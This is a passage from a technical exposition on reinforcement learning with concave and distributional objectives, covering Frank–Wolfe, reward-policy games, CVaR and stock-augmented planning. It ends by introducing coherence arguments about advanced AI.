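An agent can be made to explore by maximising the entropy of its visits, −Σ d(s, a) log d(s, a), which is highest when visits are even. With 100 state-action pairs, an agent that could divide its time equally would score log 100, or about 4.6, and one that repeated a single pair forever would score 0. An agent can be made to imitate an expert by maximising F(d) = −Σ (d(s, a) − d\*(s, a))², where d\* is the expert's occupancy measure.

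### Why no fixed reward works

Suppose a robot makes each delivery by road or by canal path, and its operator wants equal wear on both. Let d be the share of trips by road, and let

F(d) = −(d − ½)².

The only optimum is d = ½. No fixed rewards of r₁ per road trip and r₂ per canal trip can make ½ the only optimum, because the average reward, dr₁ + (1−d)r₂, is linear in d. As with the fixed penalty for road damage earlier, the robot always takes the same route unless the two rewards are equal, in which case every d is optimal.

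For some environments and some concave functions F, no reward that depends only on the current state and action has the same set of optima as F. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) states this as a general lemma and credits it to *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021). The earlier paper argues that every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but some concave functions, such as entropy, have no such policy.

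The lemma matters to anyone who tries to infer goals from behaviour. Çelikok and colleagues imagine a ship's captain choosing between ports worth 10, 5 and 1, with dangerous water worth −100 along the way. The captain is under strain, and departing from habit takes mental effort. The captain knows that mistakes are likely, so takes a route to the second-best port that leaves room for error. We can model the captain as maximising expected reward minus a penalty for departing from habitual behaviour, an objective that is concave in d. But a method that assumes ordinary reward maximisation will reject the captain's true rewards, however much data it has, because under those rewards the only optimal policy is to sail straight to the best port.

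*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* claims that an algorithm for ordinary rewards can solve these problems if we keep changing the reward. This is consistent with the lemma, though the title may seem to contradict it.

### Frank–Wolfe

The simplest way to change the reward is an optimisation method called Frank–Wolfe. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of F at the current d, and use it as a temporary reward: r(s, a) is the rate at which F rises with d(s, a).
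2. Solve the ordinary problem with reward r, which gives a new occupancy measure v.
3. Replace d with (1−η)d + ηv, where η is a step size between 0 and 1.

The temporary reward is the local utility function of the previous section, applied to visits instead of outcomes.

In the road example, the slope of F is 1 − 2d, so the robot's reward is 1 − 2d for a road trip and 0 for a canal trip. We start with a policy that always takes the road, so d = 1 and the road reward is −1. The best response is to always take the canal path. With a step size of ½, d becomes ½, the road reward becomes 0, and the two routes tie. If the robot then picks the road, a step size of ⅓ raises d to ⅔ and lowers the road reward to −⅓, so the robot switches back to the canal path. A step size of ¼ returns d to ½.

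With these step sizes, d is the plain average of all the policies so far, and its values are 1, ½, ⅔, ½, ⅗, ½ and so on. After an odd number n of policies, d exceeds ½ by 1/(2n), so F = −1/(4n²). With 101 policies, F is about −0.00002.

Each policy in the sequence always takes the same route and scores −¼ by itself, so keeping only the last one would be a mistake. The robot can instead pick one of its past policies at random for each run, or convert the average d into a single policy, which here means tossing a coin before every trip. Both options have the same occupancy measure.

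How fast Frank–Wolfe converges depends on how quickly the gradient can change. Suppose the gradient is L-Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most L times the distance moved, and let D be the largest distance between two occupancy measures. If F(d) is currently g below its maximum, one step reduces the gap to at most

(1−η)g + ½Lη²D².

The first term comes from concavity, because the gain in F predicted by the temporary reward is never smaller than the actual gain. The second is the error from treating F as linear over the step. If we solve each ordinary problem exactly and set η = 2/(k+2) at each step k = 0, 1, 2, …, the gap after k steps is at most 2LD²/(k+2). Ten times the accuracy therefore takes about ten times as many steps.

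We can also tell when to stop without knowing the optimum. Because F is concave, F(d) is below its maximum by at most the amount of temporary reward the robot could gain by switching to the best policy for that reward. At d = 0.6, a road trip earns −0.2, so the robot earns −0.12 on average and could earn 0 by always taking the canal path. F(0.6) is therefore within 0.12 of the maximum (the true gap is 0.01). Çelikok and colleagues describe a result by Matthieu Geist and co-authors that restates this in terms of a crowd, whose equilibrium is the optimum of F. If thousands of robots each earned 1 − 2d for taking the road, where d is the share of all robots on it, only d = ½ would leave none of them with a reason to switch.

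### Why entropy needs smoothing

Entropy is continuous, but its gradient isn'tLipschitz. Each state contributes −x log x to the entropy, where x is the share of visits to that state. The slope of this term is 3.6 at x = 0.01, 12.8 at x = 0.000001, and infinite at x = 0. Frank–Wolfe can't start from a policy that never takes the canal path, because it needs a finite gradient at its starting point.

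The usual remedy is to replace x log x with (x+τ) log(x+τ) for some small τ > 0. The slope is then finite everywhere and L = 1/τ. A smaller τ approximates entropy more closely but weakens the guarantee. With 100 state-action pairs and τ = 0.001, L is 1,000 and smoothing can change the score by up to about 0.7, out of a maximum of 4.6. With τ = 0.0001, the change is at most about 0.09, but L is 10,000 and the Frank–Wolfe bound on the number of rounds is ten times as large.

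### A game between a policy and a reward

Zahavy and colleagues treat Frank–Wolfe as one strategy in a game. A smooth concave function is the minimum of its tangents, and each tangent is an ordinary reward plus a constant. For the road example,

F(d) = min over r of [ r(d − ½) + r²/4 ].

The bracketed expression is smallest when r = 1 − 2d, where it equals −(d − ½)². Maximising F is therefore a contest between two algorithms. The policy player chooses d to make the expression large, and the reward player chooses r to make it small. For any fixed r, choosing d is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem.

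At equilibrium, r = 0 and d = ½. Every policy is a best response when r = 0, so knowing the equilibrium reward doesn't solve the problem. The solution again comes from averaging the policies over all rounds.

A player's average regret is how much worse it does per round than the best single choice in hindsight. If the policy player's average regret after K rounds is at most ε₁ and the reward player's is at most ε₂, the average occupancy measure is within ε₁ + ε₂ of optimal. Standard learning algorithms have average regret of about 1/√K. If each player's average regret is at most 1/√K, the average occupancy measure is within 0.01 of optimal after 40,000 rounds.

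Frank–Wolfe is the version of the game in which the reward player uses the gradient at the average of past play and the policy player solves its problem completely each round. Both players can also take smaller steps. The policy player can make one small improvement before receiving the next reward, as practical deep-learning systems do. The reward player can change r gradually, which helps when F has kinks, such as the one at the peak of −|d − ½|. The analysis still needs bounded rewards, so it doesn't cover unsmoothed entropy.

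According to Zahavy and colleagues, many existing algorithms are instances of this game. One is an imitation method that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng published in 2004, which is essentially the Frank–Wolfe algorithm. Constrained problems also fit. In these, the reward player raises the penalty on whichever limit the policy breaks.

### Policy gradients and hidden convexity

Large systems rarely compute occupancy measures. They adjust the parameters of a policy in the direction that improves the objective. This is still possible with a concave F, because the slope of F with respect to the probability of action a in state s is

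d(s) × Q(s, a),

where d(s) is the share of time spent in s and Q(s, a) is the value of taking a there, measured in the temporary reward. Ordinary policy gradients have the same form with a fixed reward.

However, F may not be concave in the policy even when it is concave in the occupancy measure. Suppose a robot leaves its depot with probability p and then turns left at a junction with probability q. Only a left turn leads to a delivery, so the chance of a delivery is pq. This is 0 at p = q = 0 and 1 at p = q = 1, but halfway between it is ¼, which is below their average of ½. The chance of a delivery therefore isn't concave in (p, q), even though it is linear in the occupancy measure.

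*Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (Fatkhullin, He and Hu, 2024) studies problems like this, which become convex after an invertible change of variables that we may not be able to compute. (The paper minimises convex functions, which is equivalent to maximising concave ones.) It assumes that changing the policy by some amount changes the transformed variables, here the occupancy measure, by at least μ times as much, for some fixed μ > 0. Because F is concave, it rises along the straight line in the polytope from any suboptimal policy's occupancy measure to the best one, at least in proportion to the distance covered. The assumption about μ ensures that nearby points on this line correspond to nearby policies. A small change can therefore improve any suboptimal policy, so gradient ascent has no suboptimal local maximum to stop at.

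The robot violates the condition at p = q = 0, because it never leaves the depot and changing q doesn't affect its visits. Both slopes of pq are zero there, so gradient ascent never moves, although p = q = 1 is best. Starting some runs at the junction would give the objective a positive slope in q, so gradient ascent could move. In general, policy gradient methods need every state that matters to have some chance of being visited.

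With exact gradients, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the optimum grows roughly as 1/ε. With noisy gradients from sampled runs, the bound is about 1/ε³, or 1/ε if the reformulated problem is strongly convex, meaning it curves by at least a fixed amount everywhere.

The noisy bound also grows as 1/μ⁴, so its constants can be very large. At μ = 0.025, that factor alone is about 2.6 million. Hidden convexity rules out false peaks, but progress can still be very slow. Fatkhullin and colleagues cite a function with hidden convexity and a single minimum on which any descent method, from a certain starting point, needs a number of steps exponential in the dimension to reduce the value by 75%.

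| Method | Needs, besides concavity | Rounds to get within ε |
|---|---|---|
| Frank–Wolfe | Lipschitz gradient, exact solution each round | about 1/ε |
| Game | bounded rewards, two low-regret players | about 1/ε² |
| Policy gradient, exact | smoothness in the policy, μ > 0 | about 1/ε |
| Policy gradient, noisy | the same, with bounded noise | about 1/ε³ |

The rounds aren't equally expensive. A Frank–Wolfe round solves a whole reinforcement-learning problem, while a noisy gradient step may use a single run.

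### Learning in an unknown environment

An agent that doesn't know the transition probabilities has to estimate its own occupancy measure before it can compute a temporary reward. Zahavy and colleagues proved that about 1/ε² samples are enough for the policy player, but they assumed the reward player knows the true occupancy measure. Estimating it again for each policy raises the total to about 1/ε³. They conjectured that reusing old data would bring the total back to 1/ε².

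That has since been shown in several settings. Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, report that Bianca Marin Moreno and co-authors reached this rate in 2025 for environments small enough to list every state. Their own paper extends it to larger environments with a simple structure, in which

P(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)ᵀ M ψ(s′).

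Here φ and ψ are known lists of features and M is an unknown matrix. With a million states and five actions, a full table of transition probabilities has 5 trillion entries, while M has 10,000 if φ and ψ each contain 100 features.

In each round, the algorithm runs its current policy and fits M to the observed transitions. It then uses M to estimate the occupancy measure and, from that, the temporary reward. Next, it estimates the value of each action, adding a bonus where data are scarce so that the agent explores. Finally, it shifts probability towards the actions with higher values.

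If the algorithm collects a fresh batch of runs every round, the total number of runs grows as 1/ε⁴. Reusing old runs is harder, because averages over them describe the old policies. Lin and colleagues instead use old transitions to predict the features the current policy would meet later in a run, working backwards one step at a time to the start. This version needs about 1/ε² runs, but keeping the policy in a simple class adds an error. Halving ε takes 4 times as many runs, compared with 16 times for the first version. A variant that needs only φ keeps the 1/ε² rate.

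The proofs assume that F has bounded slopes and a Lipschitz gradient, and that each entry of the gradient depends on only one or a few entries of d. The guarantee applies to a random mixture of all the policies tried. A 2026 paper by Florian Wolf and co-authors on exploration under constraints reportedly gives a guarantee for the last policy, but its bound is about 1/ε⁶.

The experiments used small grids and 40-step runs. On a four-room grid with 104 free cells, one goal was to maximise entropy and another was to divide the final positions among three target cells. A third goal, on an empty grid, was to match a heart-shaped pattern of final positions. Two versions of the algorithm, one that reuses data and one that uses fresh batches of runs, both learned the intended patterns. With 50,000 runs each, the version that reuses data had lower average regret on the two four-room goals than the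 fresh-batch version did at any of five batch sizes from 10 to 5,000 runs.

These results check that the method works but are little evidence of how well it scales. The features came from the true transition matrix, which a real agent wouldn't have, and there was one for each free cell. The comparison included no algorithms from other papers, and the settings weren't retuned for each batch size. The theory also doesn't explain the entropy result. The experiments used τ = 10⁻⁸, so L is 100 million, and the bound for the data-reusing version contains a factor of L², or 10¹⁶. The algorithm did well with 50,000 runs, so either the bound is very loose or typical problems are much easier than the worst case.

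### Average visits and single runs

Suppose the robot tosses a coin each morning to choose its route for the whole day. Over many days, half its trips are by road, so d = ½ and F(d) = 0, the best possible score. But on any one day its share of road trips is 1 or 0, so that day's score is −¼. If the operator cares about wear within each day, this policy is as bad as always taking the same route.

Lin and colleagues credit a 2023 paper by Mirco Mutti and co-authors with distinguishing F of the average visits from the average of F over runs. When F is concave, the second objective is never higher than the first. The algorithms described above all maximise the first. In the three-target experiment, an even split of final positions scores −4/3 on the first objective, but no single run can score above −2 because each run ends in one cell.

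If F is linear, the gap is zero for every policy, so the distinction doesn't arise for ordinary reward. The gap also shrinks when the score covers many runs together. If 25 robots each toss a coin in the morning and the operator scores the whole fleet's share, the expected score is −1/(4 × 25) = −0.01.

A long run can have the same effect, but only if the policy varies its behaviour within the run. A robot that tosses a coin before every trip has an expected score of −1/(4T) over T trips, which approaches 0 as T grows. If it tosses only once, in the morning, the score stays at −¼ however long the day is. The gap also persists if an early choice permanently cuts off part of the environment. It persists under discounting as well, because the first few trips have much of the total weight. With γ = 0.9, tossing a coin before every trip scores about −0.013 even over an endless run.

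The robot can do better by alternating, which requires it to remember its last trip. It then scores exactly 0 over any even number of trips, and about −0.0007 in the discounted case. Remembering the past can improve single-run scores, but for ordinary rewards it never improves on the best policy that looks only at the current state, as the survey *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) notes.

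In general, the agent has to keep count of its visits so far. If we add the counts to the state, the problem becomes an ordinary one with a single reward at the end of the run, and the Bellman equation applies. However, the number of possible combinations of counts can become very large. For 100 trips, it rises from 101 with two routes to about 4.3 trillion with ten.

The two objectives also differ over independence. An agent that averages F over runs is maximising expected utility, so it satisfies the axiom, while one that maximises F of its average visits can violate it by strictly preferring a coin toss. The same concave F can therefore describe either kind of agent, depending on whether we apply it before or after averaging. (Measures of risk in the total reward depend on how runs differ, which average visits don't record.)

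### When F is not concave

Suppose the operator would rather wear out one route completely than damage both, and sets F(d) = (d − 0.4)². The best policy always takes the road and scores 0.36. If Frank–Wolfe starts at d = 0.3, the slope there is −0.2, so the algorithm moves towards the canal path and ends at d = 0 with a score of 0.16. A convex F always has a deterministic optimal policy, but finding it may require comparing many corners of the polytope.

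The game can still be played when F isn't concave, but it then optimises the lowest concave function above F instead of F itself. Zahavy and colleagues point out that its result still gives upper and lower bounds on the optimum of F. These bounds can be far apart. For F(d) = (d − ½)², the lowest concave function above F is ¼ everywhere, so all policies tie. The average policy might be d = ½, which scores 0 under F, and we would learn only that the optimum is between 0 and ¼.

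Local search can still work well when the goal is to maximise a convex function of occupancy measures. DIAYN, a popular algorithm, has such a goal. It trains a set of policies, or "skills", to visit states that are as different as possible, by rewarding each skill for visiting states that make it possible to tell which skill is running. If two skills behave identically, the reward is zero everywhere and training does not separate them. But if one takes the road 51% of the time and the other 49%, with both otherwise taking the canal path, the first earns slightly more on the road and the second slightly more on the canal path. Training widens this difference until the first always takes the road and the second always takes the canal path, which is the best possible result.

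Some rankings that no concave function can represent are easy to optimise in another way. One example is the robot's ranking of options by expected reward per expected hour. The robot can guess a rate g, subtract g from the reward for every hour worked, and solve the resulting ordinary problem. In its earlier choice between a four-hour job worth 3 and a one-hour job worth 0.7, a guess of g = 0.7 gives the long job a score of 3 − 2.8 = 0.2 and the short one 0. The robot therefore picks the long job and updates its guess to that job's rate, 3/4 = 0.75. With g = 0.75, the long job scores 0 and the short one −0.05. Neither scores above 0, so 0.75 per hour is the highest rate the robot can reach.

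## Optimising the distribution of total reward

An operator who wants to avoid bad runs needs a score for the whole distribution of the return G. The simplest score is the expected utility E[u(G)], where u is concave, as it is for a risk-averse investor.

An agent with this score satisfies the vNM axioms but usually violates memorylessness, because past reward can change which future it prefers.

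### Why past reward matters

Suppose a robot's utility is √G, where G is its total reward, and on its last step it can take a sure reward of 4 or an even chance of 0 or 10. If it has earned nothing, the sure reward gives a utility of √4 = 2 and the gamble gives an expected utility of ½√10 ≈ 1.58, so it takes the sure reward. If it has already earned 100, the sure reward gives √104 ≈ 10.198 and the gamble gives ½(√100 + √110) ≈ 10.244, so it gambles. Its choice switches when it has earned 2.25, where both options give 2.5.

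No policy that depends only on the robot's physical state can be right in both cases. If we add the total so far to the state, the problem becomes an ordinary one in which the reward for each step is the resulting rise in utility. A robot whose total goes from 100 to 104 then receives √104 − √100, or about 0.198. This makes the state space larger. With 10 physical states and 1,000 possible totals, the robot has to plan for 10,000 combinations.

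Exponential utility avoids this cost. If u(G) = −e^(−αG) for some positive α, and the robot has already earned c, then

−e^(−α(c+G)) = e^(−αc) × (−e^(−αG)).

Past reward multiplies the utility of every option by the same positive number, so it never changes which option is best. With α = 0.1, the gamble is as good as a sure 3.80 whether the robot has earned 0 or 100, and it always takes the sure 4. Let v(s) be the sure reward that is as good as the best plan from state s. If the reward for each action is fixed, v satisfies a version of the Bellman equation:

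v(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) − (1/α) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) e^(−αv(s′)) ].

Howard and Matheson published an equation of this kind in 1972. As α approaches 0, it becomes the ordinary Bellman equation without discounting.

With discounting, the robot's best choice depends on the time step, but still not on the reward it has accumulated. A reward one step later counts γ times as much, so the robot should treat it with a risk aversion of αγ, then αγ² at the next step, and so on. With γ = 0.9, the gamble is as good as a sure 3.80 at the first step, 3.91 at the second and 4.01 at the third. The robot should therefore refuse the gamble at the first two steps and accept it from the third onwards.

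### What planning without memory can optimise

*Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) examines which other scores have this advantage. It considers runs of a fixed length without discounting, and a planner that works backwards from the end. For each state and action, the planner stores the probability distribution of the future return. It then keeps only the distribution with the highest score in each state.

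If the score is continuous in the Wasserstein distance, this method finds an optimal policy in every environment only when the score ranks distributions by expected return or by an exponential utility. (The exponential can also be a risk-seeking one, with α negative.)

The proof starts from two properties the score must have. Mixing each of two return distributions with the same third one must not reverse their ranking, because the planner's choice in each state doesn't depend on the other states that chance could have produced. Adding the same constant to every return must not reverse the ranking either, because the planner's choice doesn't depend on what the agent has already earned.

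With continuity, the property about mixtures gives the agent a utility function f, by the vNM theorem. Now let φ(h) be the sure amount that is as good as an even gamble between 0 and h. The property about constants means that this tie survives when we add any x to all the returns:

½f(x) + ½f(x + h) = f(x + φ(h)).

Differentiating twice with respect to h and then setting h = 0 shows that f″(x) is the same multiple of f′(x) at every x. Only linear and exponential functions satisfy this.

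Storing the full distribution doesn't enlarge the class of objectives that can be optimised, because the missing information is how much reward the robot has already collected. At the robot's last step, the planner has the exact distribution of rewards for both the sure option and the gamble. But it has to discard one of them before it can tell whether the robot will arrive with 0 or with 100.

Full distributions are more useful for evaluating a fixed policy, where there is nothing to discard. Marthe and colleagues tested such an evaluation on a 70-step run with a coin-flip reward at each step, approximating each distribution by 1,000 equally likely values. The error in the final distribution was about half their theoretical bound, which grows with the square of the run's length.

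### Adding a running total

Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, supply the missing information with a running total called the stock, which Bäuerle and Ott introduced in 2011. The stock starts at a number the designer chooses, and a reward r changes it from c to

c′ = (c + r)/γ.

Dividing by γ keeps the stock in the units of the current step. Suppose γ = ½ and the robot's target is a return of exactly 1, so its stock starts at −1. If its first reward is 0, the stock becomes −2. The robot now needs a reward of 2, because a reward at the second step counts half as much.

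The planner stores a distribution of future returns for each combination of state and stock. It picks the action that gives the best distribution of stock plus future return, according to a score K. Ávila Pires and colleagues place three conditions on K:

- Indifference to mixtures: if one plan scores at least as high as another from every state and stock, it still does when chance picks the state and stock.
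- Indifference to γ: if one distribution scores at least as high as another, it still does after we multiply all returns in both by γ.
- Lipschitz continuity: the scores of two distributions differ by at most L times the Wasserstein distance between them, for some fixed L.

Indifference to mixtures is essentially Colaço Carr and colleagues' consistency condition, which is weaker than independence.

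Every expected utility E[f(G)] is indifferent to mixtures. It is indifferent to γ if f(γx) − f(0) is the same positive multiple of f(x) − f(0) for every x, and it is Lipschitz if the slope of f is bounded. Square-root utility is indifferent to γ, since √(γx) = √γ × √x, but it is not Lipschitz because its slope is infinite at 0. Exponential utility is indifferent to γ only if γ = 1. With discounting, the stock is therefore the right memory for square-root utility but not for exponential utility, which needs a clock. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest that recording the discounted total and the current discount weight separately removes the need for indifference to γ.

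To see how the proof uses the conditions, suppose plan A is at least as good as plan B from every state and stock. We want to show that any action followed by A is at least as good as the same action followed by B. If the robot has stock c, receives r and then earns a future return G′, its stock plus return is

c + r + γG′ = γ(c′ + G′).

By assumption, A gives a distribution of c′ + G′ at least as good as B's from each next state and stock. Indifference to mixtures means this still holds when the next state and reward are random, and indifference to γ means it also holds for γ(c′ + G′). A better continuation therefore never makes an action worse, so the planner can work backwards as it does with the Bellman equation.

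The proof requires no further assumptions when the number of steps is fixed. For endless runs, Lipschitz continuity with constant L ensures that a small error in the distribution causes only a small error in the score. After n rounds of planning, the computed score is within LγⁿD of the optimum, where γ is the discount factor and D is the largest Wasserstein distance between the planner's initial guess and a distribution that some policy produces. With γ = 0.9, 66 rounds reduce this bound to less than 0.1% of its starting value.

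### What goes wrong without the conditions

Suppose K measures how close the return is to a fair coin flip between 0 and 1. K does not satisfy indifference to mixtures. For example, suppose a coin toss sends a robot either to a room where it earns nothing or to a room where it can choose between 0 and 1. In the second room it should choose 1, because its overall return is then 0 or 1 with equal probability, which matches the target. But a planner that considers the second room by itself makes the robot choose by tossing another coin, which leaves only a ¼ chance of earning 1.

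Now suppose K is the chance that stock plus return exceeds 1, with γ = ½ and a starting stock of 0. At the second step, the robot can take a sure 1.5 or an even chance of 4 or 0. The sure reward looks better then because it is certain to exceed 1. But from the start of the run it counts as only 0.75, so it always fails, while the gamble succeeds half the time. K is therefore not indifferent to γ. The designer can fix this by starting the stock at −1 and requiring a total above 0. The stock is then −2 by the second step, and the planner correctly chooses the gamble.

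Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that both conditions are necessary. If either fails, there is an environment in which the planner chooses a suboptimal policy even when it starts from an optimal return distribution.

The example for continuity resembles Wyeth and Hutter's problem of when to act. At each step, the robot can end the run for a reward of 1 or wait for a reward of 0, and a policy's score, K, is its chance of a positive return. Ending the run at any step scores 1, and never ending it scores 0. Waiting once and then following an optimal plan also scores 1. At every step, waiting therefore ties with ending the run, so a planner that starts from an optimal plan may return a policy that waits forever. It remains open whether the score has to be Lipschitz or a weaker form of continuity is enough.

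Ávila Pires and colleagues show that, for endless discounted runs, any score that is Lipschitz and indifferent to mixtures is an expected utility. An ordinary planner that knows the stock can optimise the same scores if its designer chooses the right reward.

Over a fixed number of steps, the planner can also optimise an objective that scores a policy 1 if its return is certain not to be negative and 0 otherwise. No utility function represents this ranking of policies, because the objective treats every nonzero chance of a negative return as equally bad. But this adds little to the behaviour the planner can produce, because an ordinary planner can also find an optimal policy by maximising the chance that the return isn't negative. If some policy makes that chance 1, the ordinary planner finds one, and if none does, every policy scores 0 and is therefore optimal.

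### Conditional value-at-risk

The conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) at level τ is the average return in the worst fraction τ of cases. Suppose a robot's return is 10 with probability 80%, 0 with probability 15% and −20 with probability 5%. Its CVaR at 10% is −10, because half of the worst 10% of cases return −20 and the other half return 0. At τ = 1, CVaR is the ordinary expected return.

CVaR violates independence. At τ = ½, a sure 0 has a CVaR of 0 and an even gamble between −1 and 2 has a CVaR of −1, so the sure 0 ranks higher. Mixing each option half and half with a sure 2 reverses the ranking. The sure 0 becomes an even gamble between 0 and 2, which still has a CVaR of 0. The original gamble becomes a ¼ chance of −1 and a ¾ chance of 2. The worst half of its cases is split equally between −1 and 2, so its CVaR is ½.

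A planner can still optimise CVaR by using the formula

CVaR = max over b of [ b − (1/τ) E[max(b − G, 0)] ].

For the return above with τ = 10%, b = 0 gives 0 − 10 × 0.05 × 20 = −10, while b = 10 gives 10 − 10 × (0.15 × 10 + 0.05 × 30) = −20. The maximum is at b = 0.

For any fixed b, the planner only has to minimise the expected shortfall below b, an expected utility that meets all three conditions. Bäuerle and Ott's method starts the stock at −b, solves this problem and searches for the best b, which the agent keeps for the whole run. Ávila Pires and colleagues use the same approach with their own planner and try values of b on a grid.

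Small values of τ require more accurate planning, because the formula divides the shortfall by τ. A 1% chance of losing 1 adds only 0.01 to the expected shortfall below 0, but it lowers the CVaR at 1% from 0 to −1. Ávila Pires and colleagues state that planning accurate to within ε gives an error of at most 4ε, but this example shows that the bound can fail when τ is small.

Since CVaR is a maximum of expected utilities, it is convex in the probabilities. An agent that maximises it is risk averse about reward, but never strictly prefers a mixture of two reward distributions to both of them.

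Ávila Pires and colleagues also consider an optimistic version, the average return in the best share τ of cases. It suits searches in which failed attempts do little harm, such as looking for a faster algorithm. This score is a minimum of expected utilities over a parameter b, so it is concave in the probabilities, and a risk-seeking agent may have to randomise to maximise it. Suppose the agent can take a sure 1 or a 25% chance of 2. At τ = ½, each option scores 1, but taking the sure 1 a third of the time and the gamble otherwise scores 4/3. The two options tie at the best b, and the conditions Ávila Pires and colleagues place on the policy don't determine how often to choose each.

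### Experiments with one agent and many targets

To test these ideas, Ávila Pires and colleagues built DηN, a neural network that takes the stock as an extra input. With f(x) = −|x| and a starting stock of −3, for example, the agent tries to earn a return of exactly 3. The designer can change the target without retraining the network.

On a 4 × 4 grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, the agent averaged 6.95 for a target of 7, 3.00 for a target of 3 and −7.87 for a target of −8, over 30 training runs. With a discount factor of γ = ½ and only the positive reward, it reached targets from 1 down to 0.06 by waiting to collect the reward until discounting had shrunk it to the right size.

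They also trained the agent to reach chosen scores in the video game Pong, with these average discounted returns over 12 training runs:

| Target | Average return | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 | 1.74 |
| 2 | 1.90 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.23 | 0.29 |
| −1 | −1.03 | 0.19 |
| −2 | −2.06 | 0.18 |
| −4 | −3.97 | 0.14 |

They attribute the failure at 4 to a lack of suitable training data. The other results depended on stock editing, their term for reusing each recorded sequence of play with a different starting stock. This works because the game itself doesn't depend on the stock. They also shortened each game from 30 minutes to 25 seconds, because with γ = 0.997 and 15 actions per second, a point scored after 25 seconds counts as only about 0.32 of a point.

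In the CVaR experiment, the agent could go to a safe cell worth 1 or to a cell worth 3 behind cells that gave a reward of −2 half the time. It chose the safe cell when τ was small and the risky one more often as τ rose. But it sometimes earned 0, which is suboptimal at any τ. Estimation errors could make every action look equally good, so the agent moved at random. Meanwhile, dividing its negative stock by γ at each step made the stock more negative, until the agent could no longer earn enough to offset it.

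The test of the optimistic score shows how the stock lets an agent adapt. The riskiest path had three cells in a row, each with an even chance of giving a reward of 1.5. An agent that always followed this path would get a return of about 4.5 an eighth of the time and nothing an eighth of the time. At τ = 1%, DηN also got the top return about an eighth of the time, but it got nothing only about 3% of the time. Once it missed a reward, it could no longer reach the top return and all its actions scored equally, so it chose at random and often moved onto cells with guaranteed rewards.

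### Planning with distributions as states

A planner can do without indifference to mixtures if it considers all branches together. Bäuerle, Göll and Jaśkiewicz (2025), in *Yet Another Distributional Bellman Equation*, do this for runs of N steps by treating a probability distribution as the state. The distribution F gives the probability of each combination of physical state and reward so far. At each step, the planner chooses a decision rule π, which sets the odds of each action for every combination. F and π together determine the next distribution, T(F, π), so the planner faces no uncertainty. It works backwards from the final score H:

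J_N(F) = H(F), and J_n(F) = max over π of J_{n+1}(T(F, π)).

In the two-room example, this planner takes into account that the other room gives no reward, so it has the robot choose 1. With finitely many states and actions, an optimal policy exists whenever H is upper semicontinuous. The policy needs only the step number, the physical state and the total reward so far as inputs, although it may have to randomise.

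This planner can require much more computation than an ordinary one. With 10 physical states and 100 possible totals, an ordinary planner stores 1,000 values per step, one for each combination. This planner needs a value for every way of dividing probability among those combinations. If H is an expected utility, and so satisfies independence, J_n(F) is the average of one value per combination, and 1,000 values are enough again. Upper semicontinuity ensures that a best policy exists, and independence greatly reduces the computation needed to find it.

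Bäuerle and colleagues prove that an optimal policy exists for endless discounted runs if there are finitely many states and actions and H is Lipschitz in the Wasserstein distance. Ávila Pires and colleagues, whose setting also allows infinitely many states, had left open whether an optimum exists.

Bäuerle and colleagues also give an example in which an agent needs to know more than the physical state. An agent in a single state can take a reward of 0 or ½ at each step, with a discount factor of ½, and wants a return of exactly √2/2, or about 0.7071. Its choices have to follow the binary digits of that number (1, 0, 1, 1, 0, …), which never settle into a repeating pattern. A policy based only on the physical state can't produce them. An agent that tracks its stock can, by starting at −0.7071 and taking the ½ whenever its stock is −½ or lower.

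### Several rewards at once

When an agent has several rewards, a scalarisation function u combines them into one number. As with concave functions of visits, the agent can apply u to its average rewards or average u over runs, and the two measures can rank policies differently. If u is the smaller of two rewards, a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10) scores 5 by the first measure and 0 by the second, while a sure (4, 4) scores 4 by both.

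In *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks*, Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2026) present an algorithm that maximises the average of u over runs. They argue that this suits tasks an agent performs only once, such as a rescue mission. A neural network predicts the joint distribution of the future rewards for each action. The agent adds the rewards it has already collected to each possible outcome, applies u to each total and favours the actions with the highest average u. Chouaki and colleagues report that the algorithm learns better policies than existing methods do, and from less experience.

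They also claim that the algorithm converges to an optimal policy if u is K-Lipschitz and γK < 1, because each update multiplies differences in expected utility by at most γK. That bound can't hold in general. With one reward, one action and u(x) = x/2, K is ½, but each update multiplies the difference by γ, not γ/2.

The predictions also don't depend on the rewards already collected. During training, the algorithm chooses the next action using only the latest reward and the predicted future. For the robot with square-root utility, the algorithm would learn that the last step leads to the sure 4, since that is the better choice for a robot that has collected nothing. Suppose a robot that has collected 100 can end the run early for a sure 4.5. It should continue and take the gamble, which is worth as much to it as a sure 4.94. But the network predicts a reward of 4 from continuing, so the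 robot would tend to stop.

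## Do coherence arguments require independence or continuity?

The host with two guests violates independence, and the robot that accepts no risk of loss violates continuity, but planning methods exist for both. According to a well-known argument about advanced AI, agents like these are unlikely to last, because an agent that violates the vNM axioms will waste things it values, and so capable systems will come to satisfy the axioms. This is a coherence argument, meaning an argument that agents who violate an axiom choose badly by their own standards.

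### The claim about advanced AI

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) predicts that self-improving AI systems will clarify their goals, represent them as utility functions, and try to act roughly as economists expect rational agents to. He calls such tendencies "drives" and expects them in sufficiently advanced systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them.

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, explains the reasoning with pizza. Suppose you prefer onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. You start with a mushroom slice and pay a penny to swap it for pineapple. You then accept a free swap to onion, and another to mushroom. You now have the slice you started with and a penny less. Your strategy was dominated, because refusing every trade would certainly have left you better off. Such a series of trades is called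 a money pump.

Yudkowsky thinks a large family of theorems supports the same conclusion, that if an agent avoids dominated strategies, we can view it as maximising expected utility. He grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But if a machine is so capable that people can't spot its mistakes, it will look coherent to them.

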